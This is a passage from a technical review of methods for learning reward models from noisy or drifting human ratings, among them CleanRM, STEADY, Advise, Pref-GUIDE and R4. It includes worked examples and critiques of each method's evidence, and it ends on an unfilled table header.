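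A scorer's agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the resulting agent performed. Even without noise, some scorers for the Ant task matched the true reward closely but produced mediocre agents, while scorers for Humanoid matched it less well but produced agents that came close to the expert. The agents' robustness is therefore weak evidence that the scorers were accurate.

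The noise was also easy to average out. It depended only on the true rating, so better segments always had higher ratings on average, and there were 10,000 ratings to learn from. In a separate test without added noise, scorers trained on fewer ratings did noticeably worse. The researchers used only three random seeds per noise level and didn't test heavy noise with a small number of ratings, though a single human trainer is likely to produce that combination.

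Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, tested an alternative to squared-error regression. Their agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid, collecting three coins and heading for a goal while avoiding a dangerous cell. After 50 steps it receives one score for the whole episode, on a scale with either four or six levels. The model estimates the probability of each level with a softmax, a formula that turns any set of numbers into probabilities, and training maximises the likelihood of the scores received. The agent then tries to maximise the expected level, which is also an average.

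To add noise, they replaced a share of the scores with levels drawn uniformly at random. The agent learned more slowly as that share increased, over 6,000 episodes and 20 independent runs. One would expect this from the average scores. On the four-level scale from 0 to 3, replacing 10 per cent of the scores lowers the expected score of a perfect episode from 3 to 2.85 and raises that of a failed one from 0 to 0.15. The best behaviour stays the same, but the agent needs more episodes to find it.

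## How can errors in the ratings be corrected?

Collecting more ratings removes only random error. Correcting other errors requires extra information, such as how often people press the wrong button, a few clean ratings, or several people's opinions of the same transition.

### Known noise rates

Code a good rating as 1 and a bad one as 0. Let m be the probability that someone records a 1 as a 0, and n the probability that someone records a 0 as a 1. In this notation, the previous section's formula for the share of ratings that people record as good is

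p = (1 − m − n)·q + n

where q is the share that should be good. Solving for q gives (p − n)/(1 − m − n). The same formula can be applied to each recorded rating r to get a corrected label:

r̃ = (r − n)/(1 − m − n)

When the correct rating is 1, r averages 1 − m, so r̃ averages 1. When the correct rating is 0, r averages n, so r̃ averages 0. Each corrected label is unreliable on its own, but squared-error regression learns their average, which equals the correct rating.

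Suppose m = 0.3 and n = 0.1. A recorded 1 becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a recorded 0 becomes −0.1/0.6 ≈ −0.17. If a transition deserves a good rating 80 per cent of the time, people record a good rating 58 per cent of the time (0.6·0.8 + 0.1 = 0.58). The corrected labels average 0.58·1.5 − 0.42·0.17 ≈ 0.8, which is the true rate.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) correct the loss instead of the label in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, so their method also works for losses other than squared error. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ be the losses from comparing a prediction with 1 and with 0. We want replacement losses L₁ and L₀, for a recorded 1 and a recorded 0, that average out to the loss on the correct label:

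(1 − m)·L₁ + m·L₀ = ℓ₁

n·L₁ + (1 − n)·L₀ = ℓ₀

The solution is

L₁ = [(1 − n)·ℓ₁ − m·ℓ₀] / (1 − m − n)

L₀ = [(1 − m)·ℓ₀ − n·ℓ₁] / (1 − m − n)

For squared error and a prediction f, ℓ₁ = (f − 1)² and ℓ₀ = f². Substituting these, and writing c for the corrected label of the recorded rating, turns both formulas into

f² − 2cf + c = (f − c)² + c − c²

The part c − c² doesn't depend on the prediction, so it has no effect on training. Minimising this "unbiased surrogate loss" is therefore the same as ordinary regression on the corrected labels, so a programmer only has to change the targets.

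The correction increases the variance of the labels. The two possible labels are now 1.67 apart instead of 1, which multiplies the variance by 1/0.6², or about 2.8, raising it from 0.24 to 0.68 in the example. Clean ratings would have a variance of 0.16, so about four corrected ratings give as much precision as one clean rating. With m + n = 0.9, the variance would be 100 times larger than before the correction. At m + n = 1, people are equally likely to record "good" whether or not the transition is good, so the ratings contain no information and the formula divides by zero. The method therefore requires m + n to be below 1.

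If m and n are the same everywhere, the correction stretches and shifts all scores equally, so an agent that picks the highest score gains nothing. The correction helps when the size of the score matters, as when the agent adds it to an environment reward. It can also repair a wrong order if m and n differ between transitions and are known for each one. In the example of the arm and the obstacle, noise had shrunk the detour's score from 0.5 to 0.10 and the score for pushing past from 0.3 to 0.24. Dividing by their separate factors, 0.2 and 0.8, restores the true scores. Using the average noise rate of 25 per cent for both gives 0.20 and 0.48, so the order is still wrong.

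Noise-rate correction can't fix missing ratings. The reward-focused trainer who mostly stayed silent after bad outcomes made no mistakes in the ratings they did give, so m and n are both zero and the correction doesn't change the misleading average.

### Estimating the rates from clean ratings

The noisy ratings alone are not enough to estimate their error rates. Let m be the chance that a good transition is rated bad, and n the chance that a bad one is rated good. If people rate a transition good 58 per cent of the time, the true rate could be 80 per cent with m = 0.3 and n = 0.1, 58 per cent with no mistakes, or 50 per cent with m = 0 and n = 0.16. Collecting more of the same ratings won't distinguish these cases, because all three predict the same data.

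A few clean ratings of similar transitions can determine the true rate. They may leave m and n uncertain, since m = 0.275 and n = 0 would also turn 80 per cent into 58. This uncertainty does no harm with squared error, because either pair of values corrects 58 per cent back to 80.

CleanRM, the method that Pan and colleagues developed for language-model responses, uses clean ratings to estimate m and n separately for each response. It works as follows:

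1. A noise network reads each response that has a noisy rating and estimates its m and n.
2. The program uses these estimates to compute a corrected label.
3. It measures how far the responses and their corrected labels are, as a group, from the responses in the clean set and their labels.
4. It adjusts the noise network to reduce that distance, and repeats the process with new batches.
5. It then fixes the noise network and trains the scorer on the noisy ratings, using the surrogate loss.

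The distance in step 3 comes from *optimal transport*. Each noisy example is like a small pile of sand and each clean example is like a hole, with just enough sand to fill all the holes. Moving sand from a pile to a hole carries a penalty, which is larger if the two labels differ or if the language model represents the two responses differently. The smallest total penalty for filling all the holes, called the Wasserstein distance, measures how different the two groups are. Without the penalty for dissimilar responses, the noise network could match the overall share of good labels while giving them to the wrong responses.

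Pan and colleagues prove that the surrogate loss is unbiased if the estimated rates are correct. They also prove that the estimates approach the true rates under certain conditions. One condition is that each neighbourhood of similar responses contains both truly good and truly bad ones.

The second proof doesn't quite match the algorithm. A corrected label is always at least 1 or at most 0, whereas a clean label is exactly 1 or 0, so raising the estimated noise rates above zero can only move corrected labels further from the clean ones. If the penalty for a label mismatch is squared error, the total penalty is smallest when the estimated noise rates are zero. The proof avoids this problem by using the average of many corrected labels, but the algorithm compares them one at a time. The algorithm also rescales the penalties within each batch, which changes the solution and may be why the estimates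 are useful in practice. The experiments are therefore better evidence for CleanRM than the theorem is.

### How well CleanRM works

For each of the three datasets described in the previous section, the researchers kept 5 per cent of the training labels clean and added noise to the rest. HelpSteer has about 37,000 rated responses, so its clean set had at most about 1,850. The researchers compared CleanRM with 20 other ways of handling noise. The strongest of these was TrainRef, which also uses clean labels. The table gives R² on clean test labels.

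| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Surrogate loss, one noise rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate noise rates, forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

*Forward correction* adds the expected noise to the scorer's prediction before comparing it with the unmodified recorded rating. The second and third rows show that separate noise rates and the surrogate loss both contribute to the result.

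On PKU-SafeRLHF, a smaller language model with correction outperformed a larger one without it. CleanRM reached an R² of 0.776 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while an uncorrected scorer built on a 70-billion-parameter version reached 0.673.

On UltraFeedback, the benefit of more clean labels levelled off at about 60 per cent of the clean set, or 3 per cent of the training data. With only a fifth of the clean set and a noise rate of 20 per cent, R² was still above 0.47.

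Pan and colleagues also used the PKU-SafeRLHF scorers to train language models. They tested the trained Qwen3-8B models on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and another language model judged the answers. The share of safe answers was 66.5 per cent with the uncorrected scorer, 74.9 per cent with TrainRef and 79.4 per cent with CleanRM. Training lasted only 20 updates, so these results provide little evidence about what happens when a model optimises against the scorer for longer.

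The experiments lack an important comparison with a scorer trained on the clean labels alone. All the scorers started from a language model that had already learned to rate responses, so 1,850 clean labels might have been enough to train a fairly good one. The noise was also artificial. Its rates came from the predictions of a scorer trained on clean labels, which probably made them easier for another network to learn than real people's error rates would be.

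CleanRM can't correct a mistake that the clean ratings share. If the experts who audit the arm also fail to see the purpose of the detour, the program will treat their low ratings as correct. The clean set also has to include behaviour like the agent's, because an agent that learns something new may start to behave in ways that the estimated noise rates don't apply to.

### Robust losses

A *robust loss* limits the influence of any single rating, and it works without clean ratings or known noise rates. Suppose five people rate a clip 8, 8, 8, 7 and 0, and the 0 was a slip of the mouse. Training with squared error gives a prediction of 6.2, the mean, while absolute error gives 8, the median. The Huber loss combines the two by growing quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones. If it switches at an error of 1 point, the prediction is 7.5.

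Pan and colleagues compared several methods of this kind. Optimised gradient clipping, which limits how much a badly fitting label can change the network, reached an R² of 0.275 on HelpSteer, 0.441 on UltraFeedback and 0.757 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Its results on HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF were close to TrainRef's, even though it uses no clean labels. Co-teaching, which trains two networks and relies on the labels that they fit well, reached an R² of only 0.006 on HelpSteer.

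Gradient clipping had a lower mean absolute error than CleanRM on two of the three datasets, with 0.157 against 0.204 on UltraFeedback and 0.075 against 0.105 on PKU-SafeRLHF. That may be because absolute error favours a confident 0 or 1 over a prediction in between. Such confidence can be a disadvantage for an agent. If people rate one action good 60 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent, the median rating is "good" for both, so a scorer that learns the median gives both the same score and the agent can't tell which is better.

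Robust losses fail when most people make the same mistake. If 60 per cent of raters mark down a detour because they don't see its purpose, the 40 per cent who rate it correctly look like the outliers. A robust loss would then move the score further from the correct value than taking the mean would.

### STEADY: sorting numbers into good and bad

A 0 to 10 scale has a different problem, because a 6 may be praise from one person and criticism from another. STEADY, a filter that Yu and colleagues built after their study of 90 online workers, is meant to work out what a rating means from each person's own ratings. It assumes that the ratings come from two overlapping distributions, one for behaviour they like and one for behaviour they don't.

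The program first splits the first 20 ratings into a positive group, for those above the person's average, and a negative group, for the rest. It then adds each later rating to whichever group makes the Wasserstein distance between the two groups larger. If a rating lies within three standard deviations of both groups' means, the program also moves the lowest positive rating into the negative group and the highest negative rating into the positive group, to reduce the overlap.

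Each rating then becomes +1 or −1, multiplied by a confidence weight. The weight starts at 1 and goes up if the rating is farther from the other group than its own group's mean is. If the rating is closer, the weight is supposed to go down.

However, the published formula for the near side gives higher weights to more doubtful ratings. The weight is 1 minus the share of the rating's group that lies between the two groups' means, plus the share that lies between the rating and its own group's mean. Suppose the positive group has a mean of 8 and the negative group a mean of 3. Half of the positive ratings lie between 3 and 8, 40 per cent between 6 and 8, and 20 per cent between 7 and 8. A 7 gets a weight of 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, but a 6 gets 1 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, although it is the more doubtful positive rating. This may be a misprint, and anyone who implements the filter should check it.

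Yu and colleagues tested STEADY by training robot-arm agents with TAMER, each on one worker's ratings. They trained 45 models per condition, and each model used every rating once. They then ran each model ten times on the real arm and added up the environment rewards, for a return between −50 and 14.

| Compared with | Advantage of STEADY in average return |
|---|---|
| Good/bad ratings | 4.22 |
| Raw 0 to 10 ratings, minus 5 | 5.12 |
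| Good if above 5, otherwise bad | 4.99 |
| Good if above the average of recent ratings, otherwise bad | 6.07 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The last three comparisons are the cleanest because they use the same workers' ratings, while the good/bad ratings came from the other 45 workers.

It isn't clear which part of STEADY helped. Subtracting 5 is a crude way to find the zero point, since a worker who gives only ratings from 6 to 10 would still appear to approve of everything. Yu and colleagues didn't test subtracting each worker's own average while keeping the size of the differences. They also didn't test STEADY's two groups without the weights.

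The workers had also rated the clips beforehand, while watching a partly trained arm, so they never saw the agents that learned from their ratings. The test therefore can't show whether STEADY copes with people who change their standard when they see the agent improve. STEADY's groups keep old ratings, which is likely to be a weakness when people's standards change.

STEADY can't recover an absolute standard. If a person has seen only good behaviour and rated it from 7 to 10, the filter will still put some of those ratings in the negative group. It also can't detect that someone has misjudged a particular move, because it uses only the ratings, not the states or actions.

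### Modelling the noise in a Gaussian process

In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) taught a robot to grasp objects from an expert's numerical ratings of whole attempts. They scored attempts with a *Gaussian process*, a model that predicts similar ratings for similar attempts and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The model treats each recorded rating as the expert's true opinion plus random noise with mean zero and variance β. The program estimates β from the ratings, along with the settings that determine how quickly opinions change as attempts become less similar.

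The effect is easiest to see with k ratings of nearly identical attempts. Suppose that before any ratings the model expects a 5, with a variance of 9 for the true opinion, and that β = 2.25, equivalent to a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The prediction is then

5 + 9k/(9k + 2.25) · (average rating − 5)

The Gaussian process predicts 8.2 after one rating of 9 and about 8.8 after four ratings of 9. A large neural network trained to zero error would predict 9 in both cases. The Gaussian process's predictions are lower because it treats part of any surprising rating as noise.

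The estimated noise also helps the robot decide when to ask for another rating. The model's total uncertainty about a new rating, σ, includes both the noise and the model's uncertainty about the expert's opinion. The robot asks only if σ/√β exceeds a threshold. In the example, this ratio is 1.34 after one rating and 1.11 after four. With a threshold of 1.2, the robot would ask about another similar grasp after one rating but not after four, when most of the remaining uncertainty is noise that another rating could do little to reduce.

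This model can't correct bias. It assumes that errors average to zero, so if the expert consistently underrates a safe but awkward-looking grasp, the model learns the low score and its uncertainty shrinks with each rating. Using a single value of β also assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, so the model gives the ratings too much weight where the expert is less reliable than usual.

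### Several people rating the same transition

The simplest way to use several people's ratings is to average them. If everyone has rated the same clips, one can first subtract each person's average from their ratings, so that generous and strict raters have the same zero point. If they rated different clips, this can make the ratings less accurate, because it would also lower the deservedly high ratings of someone who happened to see mostly good behaviour.

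A plain average or majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. Suppose one rater is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are right 60 per cent of the time. The first calls a move good, and the other two call it bad. If good and bad moves are equally common and the raters err independently, the odds that the move is good are

(0.9/0.1) · (0.4/0.6) · (0.4/0.6) = 4

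The move is therefore good with 80 per cent probability, even though the majority says otherwise.

These reliabilities can be estimated without any clean ratings if at least three people rate the same items. Write aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, where pᵢ is the probability that rater i is right. For two raters with independent errors, the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is a₁·a₂. With two raters we know only this product, but a third gives two more products, and then

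a₁² = (a₁a₂)·(a₁a₃)/(a₂a₃)

In the example, the first rater agrees with each of the others 58 per cent of the time, so each of those products is 0.16. The other two agree with each other 52 per cent of the time, so their product is 0.04. This gives a₁² = 0.64, and taking the positive root gives a₁ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.9. The negative root, −0.8, would mean that the raters are usually wrong. To rule it out, we have to assume that at least one particular rater does better than chance.

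*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews many models of this kind. In the most influential, from the late 1970s, Dawid and Skene gave each rater a separate probability for every possible mistake. For good/bad ratings, this means each rater has their own m and n. An EM algorithm estimates the correct labels from these probabilities, then the probabilities from the labels, and repeats.

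The table gives the percentage of wrong labels after combining the answers of online workers in three datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Workers | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| RTE | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| TREC | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |

Estimating reliability doesn't always help. Two methods based on simpler models got 40 and 49 per cent of the RTE labels wrong, far more than majority voting did.

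For numerical ratings, a similar procedure alternates between computing a weighted average and giving more weight to the people whose ratings are closest to it. This works if everyone is trying to report the same quantity. In the card-game study described earlier, people gave partial credit by different but consistent rules, and this procedure would treat those with an unusual rule as unreliable. Pref-GUIDE, which the next section covers, combines people's judgments at a later stage, by training a separate scorer on each person's ratings and having the scorers vote.

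Reliability models can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If all the raters mark down the detour, the model counts the low rating as correct because they agree. Ibrahim and colleagues describe extensions that group people with similar errors or allow some items to be harder than others, but these still need a rater whose errors are different. They also need several ratings of the same items, which a single trainer watching a live agent can't provide.

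### Advise: deciding how much to trust the trainer

The methods so far correct the ratings or the scores learned from them. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, which uses "right" and "wrong" labels to estimate which action is best, without a score predictor. Advise combines that estimate with what the agent has learned from environment rewards.

Its single setting, C, is the probability that a label is correct. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels an action has received in a given state, minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, the probability that it is good is

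C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For Δ = 2, this probability is 94 per cent if C = 0.8 but only 60 per cent if C = 0.55. Each "wrong" cancels one "right", so only the difference between their counts, Δ, matters. Griffith and colleagues extend the formula to the case where each state has exactly one best action. The agent multiplies the resulting probabilities by those from its own experience and rescales them to add up to 1, so a few unreliable labels have little effect on an action it already knows well.

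They tested Advise with simulated trainers in small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. With a correct label on every step, Advise learned faster than the same agent without labels, and faster than three methods that turned labels into numerical rewards. With C = 0.55, which is barely better than guessing, Advise did about as well as the agent without labels, while the other three methods did worse than that agent in Pac-Man. But with labels on half the steps and C = 0.8, one of those three methods did better than Advise in Pac-Man.

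The researchers also gave Advise the wrong value of C when the true value was 0.8. Assuming 0.55 wasted most of the information in the labels, while assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games. However, they warn that overconfidence can lead to a worse final policy, especially when labels are rare. Zhang and colleagues note that a later study validated Advise with human trainers. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* calls Advise's single parameter a coarse treatment of human error.

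*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends the method to several trainers and estimates each one's C during learning. The algorithm alternates between estimating the best actions and the trainers' reliability, much like Dawid and Skene's. It also starts from what the agent has learned from environment rewards, so it has something to compare the feedback with even when there is only one trainer.

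In Pac-Man experiments, simulated trainers had a true C (the probability that their feedback is right) of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. An agent that always assumed 0.8 did badly when that was wrong, while one that estimated C did well at every level. Even a trainer who is right only 20 per cent of the time is useful once the agent has estimated C, because their "wrong" usually means "right". When C was 0.8, the agent that assumed this from the start did best, slightly better than the one that had to estimate it.

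The full system also requests labels where the agent is most uncertain. The researchers tested it in a simulator where the agent gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes, using four simulated trainers with C values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. During training, one virtual adolescent's blood sugar was in the target range 46 per cent of the time without labels, 70 per cent with labels on randomly chosen actions, and 76 per cent with labels on uncertain ones. These figures don't isolate the benefit of estimating reliability.

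Both versions of Advise assume that a trainer is equally reliable in every situation and that errors in their labels are independent. A trainer with a mistaken belief about one situation breaks both assumptions. If they wrongly label the same action "right" five times, Advise with C = 0.8 assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to that action being good. Estimating C from all their labels will do little to lower that probability if they are reliable elsewhere.

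## Do rankings or rating classes work better than regression on raw scores?

If people's standards drift and differ, the order of their ratings may be more reliable than the numbers. Several methods therefore train on that order, or on broad classes such as "bad" and "good", instead of the raw scores.

As the earlier drift example showed, regression can learn the wrong order when it mixes early and late ratings. Comparing only ratings from about the same time can avoid this. Suppose someone rating the robot arm gives 8 to moves toward the button and 6 to sideways moves, then becomes stricter and gives 5 and 3. Moves toward the button score 2 points higher in both periods.

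### The Bradley-Terry loss

Most comparison methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the scorer gives two pieces of behaviour the scores r(A) and r(B), the model's probability that a person prefers A is

P = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73 per cent. Training minimises

−[y·log P + (1 − y)·log(1 − P)]

where y is 1 if the person preferred A, 0 if they preferred B, and 0.5 for a tie.

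When a model is trained on pairwise comparisons, only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding 3 points to both changes nothing and the learned scores have no fixed zero. The size of the gap depends on how consistently raters prefer one transition to the other. If they prefer the same one every time, training keeps widening the gap, even if the preference is slight.

### Pref-GUIDE: comparing ratings within five seconds

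In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) convert live ratings into comparisons. They reuse the ratings that 50 people gave in GUIDE for Bowling and the two navigation games, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek. Each person rated for 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 minutes in each navigation game. Every rating is a number from −1 to 1, stored with three consecutive screens and the agent's actions.

The individual version trains a separate scorer for each person:

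1. It slides a window along the person's ratings. Each window holds 10 ratings, or 5 seconds of play.
2. It compares every rating in the window with every other, which makes 45 pairs.
3. It calls a pair a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the range, or 0.1 points. Otherwise the higher rating wins.
4. It trains the scorer on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Ten minutes of play produce about 1,200 ratings and 10,800 different pairs. The pairs are made from the same ratings, so they add no new human judgments, and one mistaken rating can affect up to 18 pairs.

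The window removes slow drift, but it also prevents direct comparisons between moments more than 5 seconds apart. If the agent explores well for 20 seconds and then stands still for 20 seconds, only pairs that span the change are likely to have a clearly better moment. The scorer has to learn from these few pairs that exploring is better in general.

In the voting version, each of the 50 scorers votes on every pair, including pairs from games its own rater never saw. A tie counts as half a vote. If 30 scorers vote for A, 10 vote for B and 10 tie, the label is 35/50 = 0.7. A final scorer then learns from these labels.

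### How well Pref-GUIDE works

After the rating phase, the agents trained without a person for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other games. Ji and Chen compared Pref-GUIDE with three baselines. The first, GUIDE, fits a scorer to the raw ratings by regression. The other two used the reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG without human ratings, one with only the game's sparse rewards and the other with frequent rewards designed by experts, which were available only for the navigation games.

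With ratings from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, the individual version clearly beat regression in all three games. With ratings from all 50 people, it fell slightly below regression in Find Treasure. The voting version did best in both groups, and in the navigation games it beat the expert-designed rewards.

Ji and Chen also tested the method with parts removed, using the group of 15. The individual version did worse when they removed either the short window or ties. The voting version did worse when they replaced the share of votes with a simple majority. Training one scorer on everyone's data did better than voting in Bowling but not in the navigation games.

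Voting uses 50 people's ratings while each GUIDE scorer uses one person's, so the voting results don't show that comparisons work better than regression. A fairer test would compare voting with the average of 50 regression scorers, but Ji and Chen didn't include that test. The individual version gives a fairer comparison, and its advantage depended on who was rating.

Voting doesn't seem to work by giving better raters more influence, either. The 15 people with the highest test scores made up 30 per cent of the group and contributed 30 to 31 per cent of the winning votes in every game, so their scorers agreed with the consensus about as often as everyone else's.

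### Did the ratings really drift?

Ji and Chen justify the short window by plotting their data. They passed each short recording through DINO, a network that summarises images as lists of numbers, and used t-SNE to place similar recordings close together on a flat map, with each point coloured by its rating. Neighbouring points often had very different ratings, which they take as evidence that people's standards changed over time.

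The maps don't show when each rating was given, so they can't distinguish drift from random error. A rater who pressed at random throughout would produce the same mixture of colours. The image summaries may also miss something that mattered to the rater, such as a small object or the agent's choice of action. A better test would check whether ratings for pairs of similar recordings differ more when the recordings come from further apart in the session.

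The drop in performance without the window is somewhat stronger evidence because it suggests that nearby ratings are easier to compare. In the button study, many workers became stricter or more generous on a second pass through the same clips, which is more direct evidence that raters' standards change.

### Keeping the numbers but comparing them locally

Unlike regression on raw scores, Pref-GUIDE compares only nearby ratings and keeps only their order. Comparing nearby ratings is enough by itself to remove a shift that affects them all equally.

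In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study this possibility mathematically. They suppose that a rating is the sum of the action's value, a shift shared by every action in the same context, and random noise. A context could be a prompt with several responses. They compare ordinary regression with regression on differences, which minimises

[(Ĥ(A) − Ĥ(B)) − (h_A − h_B)]²

over pairs from the same context. If the pairs include every combination within a group, this is equivalent to subtracting the group's average from both the ratings and the predictions, then doing ordinary regression. In the arm example, the early ratings of 8 and 6 become +1 and −1, and so do the later ratings of 5 and 3. The shift disappears, but the scorer still learns that the gap is 2 points.

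Subtracting each group's average loses the equivalent of one rating per group, because the average has to be estimated from the same ratings. That is a tenth of the data in groups of ten and half in groups of two.

Lee and colleagues prove that neither regression on differences nor ordinary regression is always better when the scorer is a weighted sum of features. Using differences removes the bias from a shared shift in the ratings, but ordinary regression can have less random error when there is little or no shift. In one simulation, good and bad actions rarely appeared in the same context, so most differences gave little information about which action was better. Ordinary regression did better there when there was no shift and worse once the shift was large enough.

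They also tested both methods on responses from a language model, with three existing scorers supplying the ratings. Using differences worked significantly better with all three scorers when each prompt had at least 64 rated responses. With 512 responses per prompt, it reduced the loss from choosing the wrong response by 10 to 24 per cent. People would rarely rate that many responses to one prompt.

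The same calculation would apply to live ratings if the rater's standard stayed roughly constant within a window. Regression on differences would then handle drift as Pref-GUIDE does, but without reducing every gap to a win, a loss or a tie. Ji and Chen didn't test this, so we don't know whether discarding the numbers helped or hurt their scorers.

### Pairs of scored episodes

Liu and colleagues, whose raters score whole episodes from 0 to 10, also use the Bradley-Terry loss, but they keep some information about the size of the gap. If the scores differ by g points, their label for the winner is

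y = 1 − 1/(2·(g + 2)²)

A larger gap therefore gives a more confident label. Liu and colleagues say that the label approaches 0.5 when the scores are similar, but with the setting they use it never falls below 0.875, and a gap of half a point gives 0.92.

That is too confident given the noise in their tests. They added random errors with a variance of 0.8 to each simulated score, so the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.26 points. If all true differences are equally likely beforehand, an episode that scores half a point higher is better only about 65 per cent of the time.

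The method still worked fairly well with noise. With an error variance of 0.4, it beat both hard labels and a fixed amount of softening on two simulated tasks, pressing a button and running (HalfCheetah). With a variance of 0.8, it still beat both at pressing a button but did no better than hard labels in HalfCheetah. Each result comes from only three training runs.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with PEBBLE, which asks people to compare short segments. Their agents did at least as well, although PEBBLE received more than three times as many answers. But each score covered an episode of up to 300 steps, while each comparison covered two segments of 50 steps, so the methods differed less in the amount of behaviour to watch than in the number of answers.

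They compare scores from the whole session, so their loss doesn't remove drift. Instead, their interface shows four previously scored episodes next to each new one to help people stay consistent. In a small trial with real users, about 300 scores were enough to train a good button-pressing policy. The paper reports two users in one place and four in another.

### Rating classes

People can also sort behaviour into a few classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". White, Wu and colleagues (2023) train a scorer on such classes in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The scorer predicts a reward for each step, and they add up the rewards over a short segment, discounting later steps. They then rescale the totals so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1.

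It then sets the boundaries between classes to match how often the person used each class. If someone rated 4 of 10 segments "bad", the first boundary goes halfway between the fourth- and fifth-lowest totals. A generous rater therefore gets a lower boundary for "good" than a strict rater does.

For a total R and a class with boundaries B_low and B_high, the probability of that class is proportional to

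e^(−k·(R − B_low)·(R − B_high))

The exponent is positive inside the class and negative outside it, and k sets how consistent the rater is assumed to be. Suppose k = 30, the boundaries are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and a segment has a total of 0.3. The model gives "bad" a probability of 89 per cent, "neutral" 11 per cent and "good" less than 0.01 per cent. The training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the class the rater chose.

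White and colleagues compared ratings with pairwise comparisons in a study of 20 people, who trained simulated agents to run, swim or do a backflip. Everyone spent 30 minutes rating segments as good or bad and another 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and they found rating less demanding and less frustrating. The agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. The study didn't include regression, so it is better evidence about how to question people than about how to fit their answers.

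The best number of classes varied. When one of the researchers rated a running task, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. With simulated ratings, more classes improved a walking agent's performance but worsened a four-legged agent's. Boundaries based on class frequencies can't correct drift during a session, because the program counts early and late ratings together.

### Combining classes with regression

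In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) add a regression term to this method. They object that cross-entropy treats classes as unrelated, so mistaking a 3 for a 4 is penalized as much as mistaking it for a 1. That applies to an ordinary classifier but not really to White and colleagues' model, because it calculates every class probability from a single total. In the example above, the loss is 2.2 if the person chose "neutral" and 9.4 if they chose "good".

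The regression term also gives each class a numerical target. Wu and colleagues add up the rating over the steps of the segment, multiply by 0.5, add 1 and take the logarithm. For a 50-step segment, classes 0, 1, 2 and 3 get targets of about 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The zero target for the worst class gives the scorer a fixed zero point. But the formula also makes the gap between classes 0 and 1 about five times the gap between classes 1 and 2, regardless of how far apart the rater thinks they are.

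The full loss combines the classification loss C and the regression loss S:

C/(2λ₁²) + log λ₁ + S/(2λ₂²) + log λ₂

Training learns λ₁ and λ₂, which set the weights of the two losses, along with the scorer. The best values of λ₁² and λ₂² are the current values of C and S. Each loss's weight is therefore inversely proportional to its size, and training in effect minimises the product of the two losses.

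In six simulated tasks with 2 to 6 classes, the combined loss consistently beat White and colleagues' method. It also usually beat either loss alone, though regression alone was slightly better in a few cases. A program produced all 2,000 ratings for each test from fixed reward boundaries, so the results support combining the losses when ratings are consistent but don't show how the method handles a person whose standard changes.

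### R4: squared error on ranks

R4, Kharyal and colleagues' method, keeps squared error but applies it to ranks. It draws one episode or segment from each rating class and uses the scorer to predict a total reward for each. It then ranks these totals from lowest to highest, starting at 0, and compares each rank with the item's rating. Suppose items rated 0, 1 and 2 have predicted totals of 4, 1 and 9. Their ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67.

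Ordinary ranks change only when two totals cross, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere, which makes them unusable for gradient descent. R4 uses *soft ranks*, which change smoothly with the totals.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a scorer minimises this loss if and only if it puts all the rated classes in the correct order. White and colleagues' loss lacks this property because it pulls the totals in each class toward the middle of that class. As a result, the person's true reward function may not minimise their loss if some "good" segments are much better than others.

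The proof assumes that the person has one fixed reward function and sorts behaviour into classes without mistakes, and that the scorer can represent that function. The soft ranks also have to be close to the true ones, within 0.41 of a rank when there are four classes. The result covers only the order of the rated examples. It doesn't guarantee that scores for new behaviour are correct or that the sizes of the scores mean anything.

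Drift violates the first two assumptions. R4 still fits average ratings from the whole session, so it can learn the wrong order, just as regression can.

In the human study, eight people, seven with a background in computing or AI, rated recorded clips of Reacher, in which an arm reaches for a target, and Hopper, in which a one-legged robot hops forward. They chose their own number of classes, between 4 and 12, and could skip clips. The researchers trained five scorers on 100 of each person's ratings and then trained an agent on each scorer.

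| Task | Raters | R4, final return | White and colleagues' method, final return | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
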